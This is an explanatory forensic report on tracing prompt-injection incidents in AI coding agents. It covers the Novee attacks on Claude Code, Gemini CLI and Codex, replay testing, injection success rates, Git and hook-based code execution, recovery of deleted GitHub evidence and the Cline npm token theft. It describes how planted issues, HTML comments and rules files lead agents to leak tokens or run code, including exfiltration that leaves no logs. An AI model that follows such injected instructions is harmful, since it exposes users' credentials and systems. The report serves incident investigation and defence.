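In both leaks, the agent that caused the leak had read the issue itself. Elad Meged of the security company Novee showed at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that an agent can do harm without reading the issue. He attacked the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* reports that he used default configurations, so the vendors couldn't blame user error.

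The most important case for tracing involved a Codex workflow that checks new issues for duplicates. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* explains that instructions could persist from one agent run to the next, so an attacker could steer a second agent by having a malicious file created. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) adds that the stages of such workflows share a workspace, and later stages treat what earlier ones wrote there as trusted context. Codex's sandbox, which restricts what the agent can do on the machine, protects a list of file paths that its designers assumed needed protecting.

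An investigator who traced only the second run would find the harmful action, the tool call and the file that prompted it, and the file would look like the origin. The second agent may never have seen the issue, so searching its transcript for text written by strangers might turn up nothing. Repeating the second run from a clean copy of the project would not reproduce the harmful action, because the file would be missing.

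The investigator can get past this by treating the file's creation as another harmful action and looking for its cause. If no commit contains the file, something wrote it after the workflow fetched the project. The investigator can then search the records of earlier agent runs for an unusual phrase from the file. If one of those runs wrote the file, the phrase should appear in one of its tool calls, which the investigator can trace back to the issue as in the Pacman case. If that run's record is missing, the trace stops at the file, and only a resemblance can link the file to an issue.

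There are usually few places to look for the earlier run. GitHub's hosted machines don't outlast a job, so a file normally reaches another job only if the workflow saves it and loads it again. Within one job, the steps share a folder. A machine the organisation runs itself may keep files for weeks, so the second run could come long after the first, with nothing in the workflow's history to suggest a connection.

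Meged advises teams that use these agents to find every place where a later stage with different privileges uses an agent's output or anything else the agent can influence. That list would also help an investigator, because the text that caused the harm may have changed its form or apparent author at any of those places.

Novee's work on Claude Code also shows how a leak can be harder to start tracing. Meged found three successive weaknesses in Anthropic's GitHub action, each after a fix for the previous one. He told Help Net Security that by the last round he was recovering secrets with no connection to an attacker's server, no writes and no logs. SC Media describes one of the later methods as encoding data in requests to an attacker-controlled repository on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. With that method, an investigator would find no public pull request or comment.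 A network log might show a connection to Hugging Face, but many projects connect to it every day, and the investigator would have to notice that this project had no reason to.

ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) says Anthropic and Google patched Claude Code and Gemini CLI, while the Codex problem requires changes to the workflow. An investigator therefore can't tell from Codex's version number whether a project was exposed, and has to read the workflow file from the commit that the run used. According to SC Media, Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

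## Testing whether the suspected text caused the action

A transcript containing a planted instruction proves only that the model received it. Claude received planted text at ambient-code and at Datadog, and refused to follow it both times. In the Pacman case, the pull request matched the request in the issue, which is much better evidence that the text caused the action. But a match can mislead if the user wanted something similar, or if two files contain the same line. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, the question is whether malicious content influenced a later tool call, the value of an argument, the agent's memory or an action in the outside world. An investigator can test this by rerunning the session many times with and without the suspected text.

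### Rebuilding the session

The reruns should match the original session in everything except the suspected text. They should use the same model and coding agent versions, the same settings and permissions, the user's exact request, and the project's files as they were at the time, including files that were never committed. The coding agent matters as much as the model, as the Ghostcommit tests showed. If the agent read an issue or a web page, the reruns should use the copy in the transcript instead of the live page. They should run in an isolated virtual machine with dummy passwords, because the agent has to be free to repeat the harmful action.

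The model is the hardest part to match. Vendors retire hosted models, and a rerun on the successor tests only the successor. The same model also varies between runs, and Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that hosted models do so even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next token. The causes are rounding and the varying number of requests that a server handles together. One rerun therefore can't show whether the suspected text caused the action, so the test has to compare how often the action occurs with and without the text.

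The reruns can start from the user's request or from a point just before the suspicious decision. Starting from the request also tests whether the agent opens the file or issue containing the suspected text. Starting later leaves fewer steps to rerun, but the investigator has to restore the files and the whole conversation to their state at that point. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office of an online shop. Its program repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte before it changes anything. A real coding session would rarely pass that check, because build output contains times and temporary file names, but a large mismatch suggests that the rebuilt session differs from the original.

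Canale and Soulis also replay the agent's original action as a placebo, because an agent sometimes acts differently when rerun. Of 143 recorded runs, only 103 ended the same way in at least four of five replays. An investigator should therefore compare replays without the text against replays with it, rather than against the original session, which drew attention only because it went wrong.

Comparing the runs step by step doesn't work well either. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a study of agents that browse websites, researchers removed the option an agent had chosen and reran the agent. At the next step, the altered run and the original made the same choice only 28% of the time. It is better to count outcomes and to define harm beforehand. *ActGuard* (2026) notes that an attacker can leave the choice of tool looking reasonable and change only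 an address or a command. A definition such as "the agent added a script from this address" is therefore better than "the agent edited a page", which would also count innocent runs.

When the user's own request might explain the action, an investigator can also vary the request. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that pauses an agent before a risky step and replays the step without side effects in four versions, combining either the real request or a neutral substitute with either the original content or a cleaned copy. An investigator can run the same four versions after the event. If the harmful call still appears with the neutral request, and disappears once the content is clean, the user's request can't have prompted it.

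### A worked example

In the invented bakery case, the script could have come from the passage in the rules file or from an older page that already contained it. The investigator restores the project and asks for a contact page 40 times, 20 times with the passage and 20 times with harmless style advice of the same length in its place. The older page stays in the project for all 40 requests. The investigator alternates the two versions so that any change on the vendor's side during the day affects both alike. The script appears in 12 of the 20 pages made with the passage and in none of the 20 made without it.

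Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so lopsided a result if the passage made no difference. In that case, the 12 pages with the script would be a random 12 of the 40. There are 5,586,853,480 ways to pick 12 runs out of 40, and in 125,970 of them all 12 come from the 20 runs with the passage:

125,970 / 5,586,853,480 ≈ 0.00002

The test is one-sided because only an increase in harm would be evidence that the passage caused it. The p-value is the chance of seeing an increase at least this large if the passage had no effect, not the chance that the passage had no effect.

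The older page was there in all 40 runs, so it can't explain the difference. It may still have a weak effect of its own, because 20 runs without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 14% (0.86 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.05). Twenty runs per group can also be too few to detect a weaker effect of the suspected text. If no run without the text does harm, five harmful runs with it give a p-value of 0.024, and four give 0.053, just over the customary threshold of 0.05.

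If the passage works in only 2% of runs, all 20 runs with it will come out clean with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. A 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once requires at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or 149, runs. At $0.39 per run, the cost of the ambient-code review, that is about $58, which is cheap for a serious incident. But one harmful run in 149 with the passage and none in 149 without it is almost no evidence that the passage caused the harm. If the passage had no effect, a single harmful run would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the probability that five would all fall in the group with the passage is about 0.03. At a 2% rate, it takes 250 runs with the passage, on average, to collect five.

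### Published success rates

Whether 20 runs are enough depends on how often injections work, and the published figures vary widely. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the vendor's report on the model, and give figures for two other Claude models by number of attempts. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one style of attack on GPT-4o in four simulated workplaces. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) cites two results for Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which the agent approves many of its own actions. The table also includes tests by Forever, the company that found the poisoned file in a customer's Downloads folder.

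| Target | Design | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacker has 100 attempts | 21.7% | Hamsen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacker has 100 attempts | 40.7% | Hamsen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attacker has 10 attempts | 58.4% | Hamsen and colleagues, 2026 |
| GPT-4o with simulated tools | One style of attack, 105 to 560 cases per workplace | Slack 92%, banking 65%, travel 54%, office work 23% | Jia and colleagues, 2025 |
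| Codex | One poisoned AGENTS.md, repeated runs | More than 90% | Forever, October 2026 |
| Claude Code | One poisoned CLAUDE.md, repeated runs | About half | Forever, October 2026 |
| Claude Code, Auto Mode | Commissioned evaluation | 0.00% | Heaton, 2026 |
| Claude Code, Auto Mode | Independent researcher | About 60 to 80% | Heaton, 2026 |

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. About one in five attackers succeeds against Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.24%. The same calculation gives about 8.4% for Haiku 4.5. These per-attempt figures are rough because an attacker can learn from each failure. They also differ from what an investigator measures, because a replay repeats one fixed text.

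For GPT-4o under a single style of attack, the rate in Slack is four times the rate in office work. An investigator who used the average of the four settings as the model's rate would be wrong for all of them.

Most of these models are no longer the newest. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes injections that led to unauthorised code execution in Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and in Codex with GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to assess the code of a third-party library. The brief shows that recent models can still follow injected instructions, but it doesn't report how often the injections succeed, which would be more useful for planning a replay.

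### Why a near-zero rate doesn't clear a text

The two results for Auto Mode are the clearest warning against judging a single incident by a benchmark, and Heaton thinks both are probably honest. A benchmark measures an average over the attacks it includes, and the text in a given incident may be more effective than any of them.

An attack that fails 99.9% of the time can still have caused the compromise under investigation. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned documentation and it works on one in 1,000, about ten will follow its instructions. The other 9,990 or so users have nothing to report, so an investigator hears only from users whose agents were compromised.

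The strength of the evidence against a text depends on how often the text leads to this particular harm compared with how often the harm happens without it. Suppose a page loads a script from an odd address that appears in only one file the agent read. A model would almost never invent that exact address, so the text is a far better explanation than chance even if it works only once in 1,000 runs, and 20 replays in which the agent doesn't add the script do little to change that. In the bakery case, the address was also in the older page, so the replays were worth doing. General harm, such as a deleted folder, doesn't point to the text in this way, because agents also delete folders by mistake.

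### Locating the passage automatically

Testing a suspected passage by replay requires first choosing the passage, and a long session may contain hundreds of candidates. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for one by splitting the model's input into 100-word passages and grouping them. It estimates how much each group contributes to the output, keeps the groups that contribute most, halves them, and repeats until single passages remain. In the paper's main tests, the inputs were 10,000 to 18,000 words long, and the planted instruction, which made the model give a wrong answer, appeared five times.

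TracLLM found 77% to 84% of the planted passages. Removing one passage at a time and looking for a change found only 13% to 18%, because when one of the five copies is gone, the other four still produce the wrong answer. Replaying a session by hand can fail the same way. If the bakery's passage were in both .cursorrules and AGENTS.md, and the agent read both files, deleting either copy would change little, and the investigator might rule out both. The investigator has to remove every copy of a suspected passage at once.

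Asking the model which passage it relied on is quick but unreliable. On one set of documents, GPT-4o named 60% of the planted passages, and only 36% when the attacker had added an instruction not to cite them. TracLLM returned five passages by default, however many the attacker had planted, so with a single planted instruction about three quarters of the passages it returned were not part of the attack. It also took six to eleven minutes per output on a server with four powerful graphics processors. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights, the model's internal measure of how much each part of the input affects the next token. Vendors of hosted models such as Claude don't normally provide these weights.

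Other methods look at different evidence.

| Method | What it needs | Measured accuracy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLocate | A text already known to contain an injection | Recovered 73% to 96% of the injected words in the GPT-4o tests | Assumes that the rest of the text is data |
| *DriftNet* (2026) | The log of the agent's steps | Exact set of injection points in 98.7% of attacked runs | A trained detector, so results may drop on unfamiliar logs |
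| Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer* | A log with the agent's reasoning, plus the harmful call | Exact injection point in 94.17% of 600 attacks | Needs the reasoning |

PromptLocate cuts a text where its meaning shifts, uses a trained detector to find the parts that read like instructions, and then looks for data that goes with them. It doesn't need access to the attacked model. In tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time after Jia and colleagues removed the text it had found. It also held up fairly well against eight attacks designed to evade it. But it looks for instructions in text that shouldn't contain any, and a rules file is mostly instructions, so I expect it to be of little use there.

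Yao and colleagues' method examines the log from the harmful tool call back to the user request before it. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each call to whatever prompted it, marks the calls that the request doesn't cover, and traces those back to a piece of outside content. Yao and colleagues hid their attacks among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In a comparison on 100 attacks, their method located the injection point in 94%, while seven other methods located it in 40% to 76%. One of the seven, having Codex read the log, found the injection point 70% of the time, but only about half of the calls it identified as part of the attack belonged to it.

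The method's score fell from 91% to 74% when it linked calls by their order alone, without the agent's stated reasoning, and that reasoning can leave out what influenced the agent. The method can also miss injections in rules files, because it reports an injection only when the trail ends at content that a tool call brought in, and the harness loads many rules files at launch without one. *DriftNet* separates injections that an agent followed from those it read and refused, and it raised no false alarms on 218 refused attacks. Both sets of results come from staged attacks, so an investigator should treat any passage such a tool identifies as only suspected and still run the replays.

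### Mistakes and stolen credentials

Agents also do harm without an attacker's help. Yao and colleagues checked 394 steps in 100 logs that contained no injection and found that 25 (about 6%) departed from the user's request. Few of those would count as incidents, but they show that an unrequested action isn't by itself a sign of injection.

Reproducing the action doesn't show that the suspected text caused it. Canale and Soulis cite a set of failed agent runs in which retrying fixed only 6.9% of the failures. An agent that deletes the wrong folder in every replay may do so even without the text, so the test is whether it stops when the text is removed.

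Sometimes removing the text makes the harm rarer but doesn't stop it. If the bakery's script had appeared in 12 of 20 runs with the passage and 3 of 20 without, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.004, so the passage would clearly raise the risk. It still might not have caused the incident, because the script also appeared in runs without it. The rates are 60% and 15%, so if the passage never prevents the harm, it caused (60 − 15) / 60, or three quarters, of the harmful runs that included it. The passage would then probably be the cause of the incident, with a one in four chance that the page would have gone wrong anyway.

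Replays can't test for a stolen credential, because the thief works from another machine. As in the Pacman case, the first sign of theft is a harmful action with no matching tool call in any transcript, if the records are complete. Harm that occurs when no session is running, or after everyone has closed their agents, also points to theft.

Coding agents leave credentials where other programs can read them. According to a write-up that Heaton cites, Claude Code on Linux stores some access tokens for MCP servers in an unencrypted file protected only by its permissions. The theft of a credential may also have begun with an injection, as in Forever's test, where a planted CLAUDE.md led Claude Code to expose the user's login token. In such a case the transcript would include the change that exposed the token, days before the harm, but not the harm itself.

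### Settings that run commands without the model

A project's settings can also cause harm, with no instruction for a model to read, as in the Git weakness that Manifold Security disclosed in September 2026. Git's performance setting core.fsmonitor names a program to run whenever Git checks for changed files, and coding agents make that check as they start. Heaton reports that the program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code it ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in.

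A harmful command that Git runs when the agent starts differs from an injection because it runs before the model has received anything. The transcript would contain no tool call for it, and a log of the machine's processes would list Git as the program that started it. To test for this, the investigator can start the agent in the suspect project on an isolated copy of the machine that can't reach the model's servers. If the harm still happens, it didn't need a model.

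How the user obtained the project is further evidence. Expert Insights quotes the researchers as saying that cloning a hostile address does nothing, "and neither does fetch or pull". A normal clone therefore rules out this flaw, but it remains possible if the project was unpacked from a zip file.

Expert Insights lists Codex among the agents still open to attack, but Heaton says version 0.131.0 fixed it and notes that OpenAI published three vulnerability records the same day. Heaton's account is more specific and probably more reliable. Version 2.1.196 of Claude Code closed the main attack route, but a second one still worked in 2.1.252. Its startup process was changed in November 2025 to avoid this kind of problem, but the old behaviour was back by version 2.1.193. An investigator should therefore test the exact version in use and not assume that a later one is safe. Heaton found no report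 that anyone had exploited these flaws.

Amazon Q's editor extensions had a similar weakness. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin of 23 June, explains that commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically when a user opened the project and agreed to trust it. The flaw affected language server versions before 1.65.0. A record that the user trusted the folder would fit this explanation, as would a command that ran when the project opened, before anyone had prompted Amazon Q.

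However, commands don't always run at the start. Datadog Security Labs lists several ways a trusted project can run code, including hooks (commands that an agent runs at set moments), editor tasks, MCP servers and environment variables. Some environment variables take effect only when a particular program starts, such as Python or Node.js. Hostile code set up this way might run just after the agent launches the project's tests, so the tests would look like the cause in the transcript. To check for this, the investigator can run the same test command by hand in the isolated copy, with the same settings loaded and no agent running.

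A vendor's post on DEV Community describes Miasma, a campaign that had compromised more than 113 GitHub repositories by June 2026. In the repository Azure/durabletask, the attackers added six files aimed at AI development tools, including a Claude Code setting that runs a command when a session starts. All six led to the same credential-stealing program. Someone who opened that project in Claude Code could have had their passwords stolen seconds after the agent started.

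## Recovering deleted issues, commits and accounts

If no transcript contains the text needed for a replay, the investigator has to find the original, which is often gone. Both attackers and defenders remove evidence. When GitHub suspends an account, its issues and pull requests usually disappear from public view, and maintainers remove suspicious branches and pull requests while cleaning up. *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, a set of slides by McCarthy and Cohen from the security company Wiz, lists deletion by attackers and deletion by defenders as separate obstacles. Investigators had to recover an issue in the Cline case, and a tag and pull requests in the Amazon Q case.

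Many planted texts stay online. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives, and found 43 attacks. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the texts were intact, one had changed and eight were gone. Seven of those eight were copies of one bait issue that a single account had filed in its own repositories. The study doesn't show that any of the 43 attacks worked. Evidence of successful attacks probably disappears more often, because a victim has more reason to clean up than a project whose agent ignored the text.

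| Source | What it can return | What it can't return |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own event feed | Recent public actions by an account or in a repository | Anything more than 30 days old |
| GH Archive | Text of issues and comments; accounts, names and times for pushes, branches, tags and forks | Files, private activity, and events it missed |
| GitHub, by commit hash | Files and history of a commit that no branch leads to | Issues and comments |
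| Web archives | Pages as a visitor saw them | Most hidden text, and anything behind a login |
| Package registries | The files as published, with the time and publishing account | Issues, and packages the registry has removed |
| Local clones | Commits from before someone rewrote a branch | Issues, and anything the clone never fetched |

Events disappear from GitHub's own feed first. GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024) announced that retention would fall from 90 days to 30 on 30 January 2025.

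### Searching GH Archive

GH Archive has collected GitHub's public events every hour since February 2011. *World of Code* (2020) points out that it holds a log of events, not the files they refer to. A push event identifies the branch and its latest commit before and after the push. When someone creates or deletes a tag, the event contains the tag's name, the account and the time, but not the commit that the tag pointed to. A fork event names the new copy, which may still have files that are no longer in the original.

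Issue events are more useful because each one contains a full snapshot of the issue, according to *OpenGitHub*, a dataset built from the same feed. GitHub lists no event type for editing or deleting an issue, so an edit isn't recorded when it happens, but labelling, assigning or closing the issue produces a new snapshot. If the text at closing differs from the text at opening, someone edited it in between, which may be enough to work out which version the agent read.

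Suppose an account called pastry-fan filed an issue in the bakery's repository on 12 May 2026, and both the issue and the account have gone. GH Archive is available through BigQuery, Google's database service, where this query looks for the issue:

```sql
SELECT created_at, actor.login, actor.id,
       JSON_VALUE(payload, '$.action') AS what_happened,
       JSON_VALUE(payload, '$.issue.title') AS issue_title,
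       JSON_VALUE(payload, '$.issue.body') AS issue_text
FROM `githubarchive.day.20260512`
WHERE repo.name = 'bakery/website'
  AND actor.login = 'pastry-fan'
  AND type = 'IssuesEvent'
ORDER BY created_at
```

The first part of the query selects the time, the account, the action and the issue's text. The table name sets the date, and the three conditions after WHERE set the repository, the account and the type of event. Days run on UTC, so an issue filed in the evening in California is in the next day's table. Removing the line with the account name would add events from maintainers who labelled or closed the issue, which include later snapshots of it.

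Google charges for the columns a query reads, regardless of how many rows it returns. Tessl's *github-archive*, a page in a directory of packaged skills for agents, lists a full day of the archive at about 3 GB and the price at $6.25 per TiB after a free monthly allowance. Searching one day therefore costs less than two cents, but a careless search over a whole year can cost several dollars or more.

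### Reading an empty result

The Tessl page for RAPTOR, an open-source security tool, reproduces GH Archive instructions that treat an empty search for someone's pull requests as proof that the person never opened one. This is unsafe because GH Archive misses events. A user reported in *Missing events* (lukaszgryglicki, 2023) that the archive had a contributor's comments and reviews on a pull request but not the event for opening it. Another developer explained in the same thread that GitHub's feed offers up to 300 events on three pages, but the archive's program reads only the first page, so it loses events on the other two in a busy second.

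In August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% of the issues that Nakibly and Babo collected directly from GitHub. The page limit may explain some or all of the gap.

If an archive holds only 2% of issues, an empty search is almost no evidence that a particular issue never existed. For an investigator who starts with a 50% probability that the issue existed, the empty result lowers it to about 49.5%. If the archive held 95% of issues, the same result would lower it to about 5%. These figures assume that the issue was as likely as any other to be archived.

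The investigator can estimate coverage for a particular case by searching GH Archive for 20 issues from the same repository and week that are still on GitHub. If 19 turn up, an empty result for the suspected issue is fair evidence that it never existed, but if none do, an empty result is inconclusive. Finding the suspected issue is much stronger evidence, since GH Archive has no ordinary way to contain an issue that nobody filed. GitHub also numbers a repository's issues, pull requests and discussions in one sequence, so a missing number suggests that something was removed, whatever the archive holds.

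Some searches come back empty because GitHub doesn't publish that type of event. RAPTOR's documentation treats a push with no workflow event within ten minutes as the sign of a direct attack with a stolen token. GitHub's 2026 list of public events contains no workflow events, so for a recent case the search would find none whether or not a workflow ran.

### What GitHub cut in October 2025

GitHub also reduced what each event contains. In August of that year, GitHub (2025) announced that from 7 October push events would lose their commit summaries and counts, and pull request events would lose fields that were slow to generate. It promised "no loss of data" because anyone could fetch the removed details from GitHub's main interface. But they can be fetched only while the original exists, so for a deleted pull request, the copy in the event could be the only one left.

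The cuts did affect GH Archive. Nakibly and Babo found no pull request descriptions in its events after 9 October 2025, and Mockus (2026) found in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* that push events in 2026 no longer list their commits. These losses are separate from the missing events, so both can affect a recent case.

| Deleted item | Event before October 2025 | Event since then |
|---|---|---|
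| Issue | Title and text | Title and text |
| Pull request | Title and description | Number, but no description |
| Pushed commits | Hash, message and author of each | Hash of the last commit only |

The text of a deleted issue can still be recovered if GH Archive captured the event. In February 2026, someone tried to steal an agent's secrets by filing an issue in microsoft/wassette. The issue was gone from GitHub by November, but it appears in Nakibly and Babo's study, whose only source for February was GH Archive.

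### Commits that no branch leads to

Investigators can often use a commit hash from the archive to recover the files. A developer can remove commits from a branch with a forced push, but Brizinov shows in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets* that GitHub still serves them to anyone who enters the hash. He took one hash from a 2015 event and opened the commit ten years later. Based on what he observed, he believes GitHub keeps these commits forever, but GitHub's staff can remove a commit on request, so investigators should download what they find.

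Each commit also contains the hash of the one before it, so an investigator who has only the last commit of a push can follow the chain back through the others. This makes up for much of the October cut as long as GitHub still serves the commits. The first four characters of a hash are enough to open a commit, so if the push event itself is missing, an investigator can try all 65,536 combinations. Brizinov says this takes a day or two per repository.

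Forced pushes have become harder to detect. Brizinov searched for push events with zero commits, which usually mean that someone moved the branch back. GitHub has since removed the commit count, so neither his search nor the same search in RAPTOR's instructions works on new events. Mockus uses the remaining hashes and counts a forced push when a push starts from a different commit than the one where the previous push ended. However, GitHub defines the starting commit as the tip of the branch just before the push, which should match the end of the previous push even if the new push is forced. A mismatch may mean that GH Archive missed a push in between. Mockus allows for gaps but assumes that they are rare, which is hard to accept for August 2026. It is safer to fetch the two commits named in a single event. If the old one isn't an ancestor of the new one, someone rewrote the branch.

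Deleting a fork often leaves its commits available too, because GitHub stores a project and its forks as one network. McCarthy and Cohen describe deleting a fork as deleting a pointer. They describe a pull request as a special kind of branch in the target project, so the pull request number in an event may be enough to fetch the proposed commits. Shared storage can also mislead investigators, because a commit from a stranger's fork can open under the official project's address even though nobody in the project made or accepted it. GitHub shows a notice on such pages that the commit belongs to no branch of the repository, but a screenshot can easily leave that out.

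### Copies outside GitHub

If the whole repository is gone and no fork survives, outside collections may have the commit. Software Heritage preserves source code, including projects deleted from GitHub, according to *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021). World of Code, a research collection, never deletes a commit it has fetched. Mockus found that it held 53% of the 1.1 billion commits that had ever appeared in GH Archive's push events. Git computes a commit's hash from its content, so an investigator can recompute the hash to prove that a copy from any of these sources is exact.

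Web archives can't be checked in this way, but they may have issues, comments and lists of commits. The Wayback Machine often lacks the page that shows a pull request's changed files, according to RAPTOR's documentation. It also saves pages as displayed, without the HTML comments that hid all 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's count. One of those attacks, in Google's gemini-cli project, looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys but contained hidden instructions for the project's agent to copy the workflow's access token to a place where later steps could expose it. GH Archive records the raw text, including the hidden comments.

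A package registry such as npm keeps the files that a project released, so it can return a poisoned README or rules file since removed from the repository, but not the issue or pull request that introduced the text. If the registry has taken down the malicious package, the best remaining copy may be in a developer's download cache or a company's mirror. If a project that installed the package has a checksum for it in its lock file, that checksum can confirm that the copy matches the installed version.

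Colleagues' local clones are worth searching too. RAPTOR's documentation recommends checking local clones for dangling commits, which no branch or tag leads to. A clone made before the forced push may still have these commits until Git's routine clean-up deletes them, so the investigator should copy the folder before running any Git command in it. A fresh clone normally lacks them because Git downloads only what the current branches and tags lead to.

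### RAPTOR and hostile text

RAPTOR's forensics command automates much of this search. An investigator asks a question, such as whether an account created tags in a particular repository on a given day, and a coordinating program runs up to 17 specialised agents. Separate agents query GH Archive, GitHub, the Wayback Machine and a local clone, and another reads a security company's report if the investigator supplies one. They write their findings to a shared file. Another agent forms a hypothesis and can ask for more evidence, by default up to three times. A verifier fetches every item again from its original source, and a checker sends the hypothesis back if any claim doesn't cite verified evidence. If the agents run out of attempts, RAPTOR still produces the report and notes the uncertainty.

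Fetching the evidence again guards against a model inventing an event or copying a date wrongly. It doesn't help with missing evidence, because a second query to an incomplete archive has the same gaps. It also doesn't test whether a conclusion follows from the records. For example, the sample timeline in RAPTOR's GH Archive instructions shows a tag that lasted about twelve and a half hours, but the analysis below it calls this a 48-hour window. The checker is supposed to catch such errors, but it is also a language model and may miss them.

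The issues, READMEs and commit messages that RAPTOR's agents read may also contain instructions an attacker wrote for a language model. These could lead an agent to leave out an event, blame another account or misuse the investigator's Google credentials, which the tool holds. RAPTOR's documentation doesn't cover this risk.

Nakibly and Babo took more care with the models that sorted their finds. They marked off the hidden text with delimiters, removed any forged delimiters from it and told the models never to follow instructions in it. Manual review still confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second model labelled as attacks, and found 11 more attacks that the model had put in another category. When they replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the HTML comments stopped all of the attacks, but an investigator can't do that because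 the comments are the evidence. It is safer to collect the records with ordinary scripts and give the text only to a model without tools or credentials, with a person checking its answers against the records.

### Names that prove little

The names and dates in a recovered commit come from the author's own computer. GitHub matches the commit's email address to an account, so a stranger who enters a maintainer's address can make the commit appear beside the maintainer's name and picture. A push event is better evidence because GitHub records the time itself and identifies the account from the credentials it received. If someone pushed with a stolen token, though, the event shows the account of the token's owner.

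McCarthy and Cohen list backdated commits, copied commit messages and disposable email addresses among the signs of a malicious account. Copying a genuine commit's message makes a harmful change look routine, so the investigator can search the project's history for the same message and compare what the two commits changed. A commit dated months before its first push is weaker evidence, because developers often work offline or rearrange old commits.

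Accounts can also imitate official ones. GitHub's automation appears as github-actions[bot], and an ordinary account name can't contain square brackets. A forged commit can still show that name as its author, but the push event would show the real account. For look-alike names, such as one with an extra hyphen, the number GitHub assigns to each account is more reliable than the spelling. That number, which the query above returns as actor.id, also distinguishes a deleted account from a new one that has taken its name.

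Account age is not much help. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, Nakibly and Babo found that the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of posting, and only two were less than a month old. Security researchers may have posted some of these attacks, and attackers using established or stolen accounts may have posted others.

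## The Cline incident: from a rogue package back to an issue title

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or as a command-line tool from npm. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish cline@2.3.0, a version of the command-line tool that Cline had not made. The attack has been traced to the title of a GitHub issue that a stranger had opened almost three weeks earlier, though some of the steps in between are still inferences. No one party did all the tracing. Cline examined the package and its own accounts, the security researcher Adnan Khan had already mapped the route, and Michael Bargury, one of RAPTOR's developers, recovered the deleted issue.

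### The package

npm lists the release at 11:26 UTC. After unpacking it, npm ran an added postinstall script, a command that a package can run on the user's machine during installation. The script installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release at 11:40, according to Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. He counts about 4,000 downloads before Cline deprecated the version, roughly eight hours after it appeared.

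Cline compared the package file by file with 2.2.3, the previous release. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, reports that the main program file had the same SHA-256 checksum in both. Only package.json, which describes the package, had changed. It had a new version number and the extra script. Outsiders could repeat the comparison because deprecation only adds a warning. The package was still on npm a day later, and Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, published its checksum.

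The accounts differ on how much harm this did. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent backdoor because it can run a background service that survives a restart. Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, found that the rogue version neither installed nor started that service. His finding is better evidence of what happened on users' machines because it concerns this package rather than OpenClaw in general.

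The first clue to the package's origin was its metadata, which lists the npm account clinebotorg as the publisher, shows that the upload came from a file on somebody's machine, and contains no commit hash. Plate compared the package with a genuine nightly build (an automatic daily test release) that came from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a named workflow holding a short-lived credential. The nightly build also had provenance, a signed statement of the commit and workflow run that produced it. The nightly build's version number ends in a Unix timestamp that converts to 12:17:39 UTC on the same day, so Cline's own pipeline was publishing normally less than an hour after someone bypassed it to publish the rogue release.

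The repository also supports this conclusion. Its tags for the command-line tool skip from 2.2.3 to 2.4.0, so there was no source version to build 2.3.0 from.

### The token

As on GitHub, the account name identifies the owner of the credentials, but not necessarily the person who used them. npm's audit logs would show more, but they aren't public. Cline, which can see its own account, attributes the release to a token it had tried and failed to revoke eight days earlier.

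GitHub held that token as a secret for Cline's workflows, including the job that publishes the nightly build. Khan (2026) pointed out in *Clinejection* that npm ties such a token to a package, and that Cline published its nightly and ordinary releases as the same package. Anyone who stole the token from the less important nightly job could therefore publish to every user. A copy stolen from a developer's laptop would have worked equally well, so this alone doesn't show where the theft happened. The nightly job is suspect because it had been failing in an odd way.

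### The nightly job and the shared cache

Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly runs failed at the end of the job, while cleaning up after GitHub's standard step for fetching a project's code. The clean-up failed without printing anything. Khan had been watching Cline's public run logs since he reported the weakness. He recognised the pattern because Cacheract, a demonstration tool he had written, takes over that clean-up stage, and a faulty takeover causes this kind of silent failure. The runs had also loaded stored data that lacked the packages it should have held.

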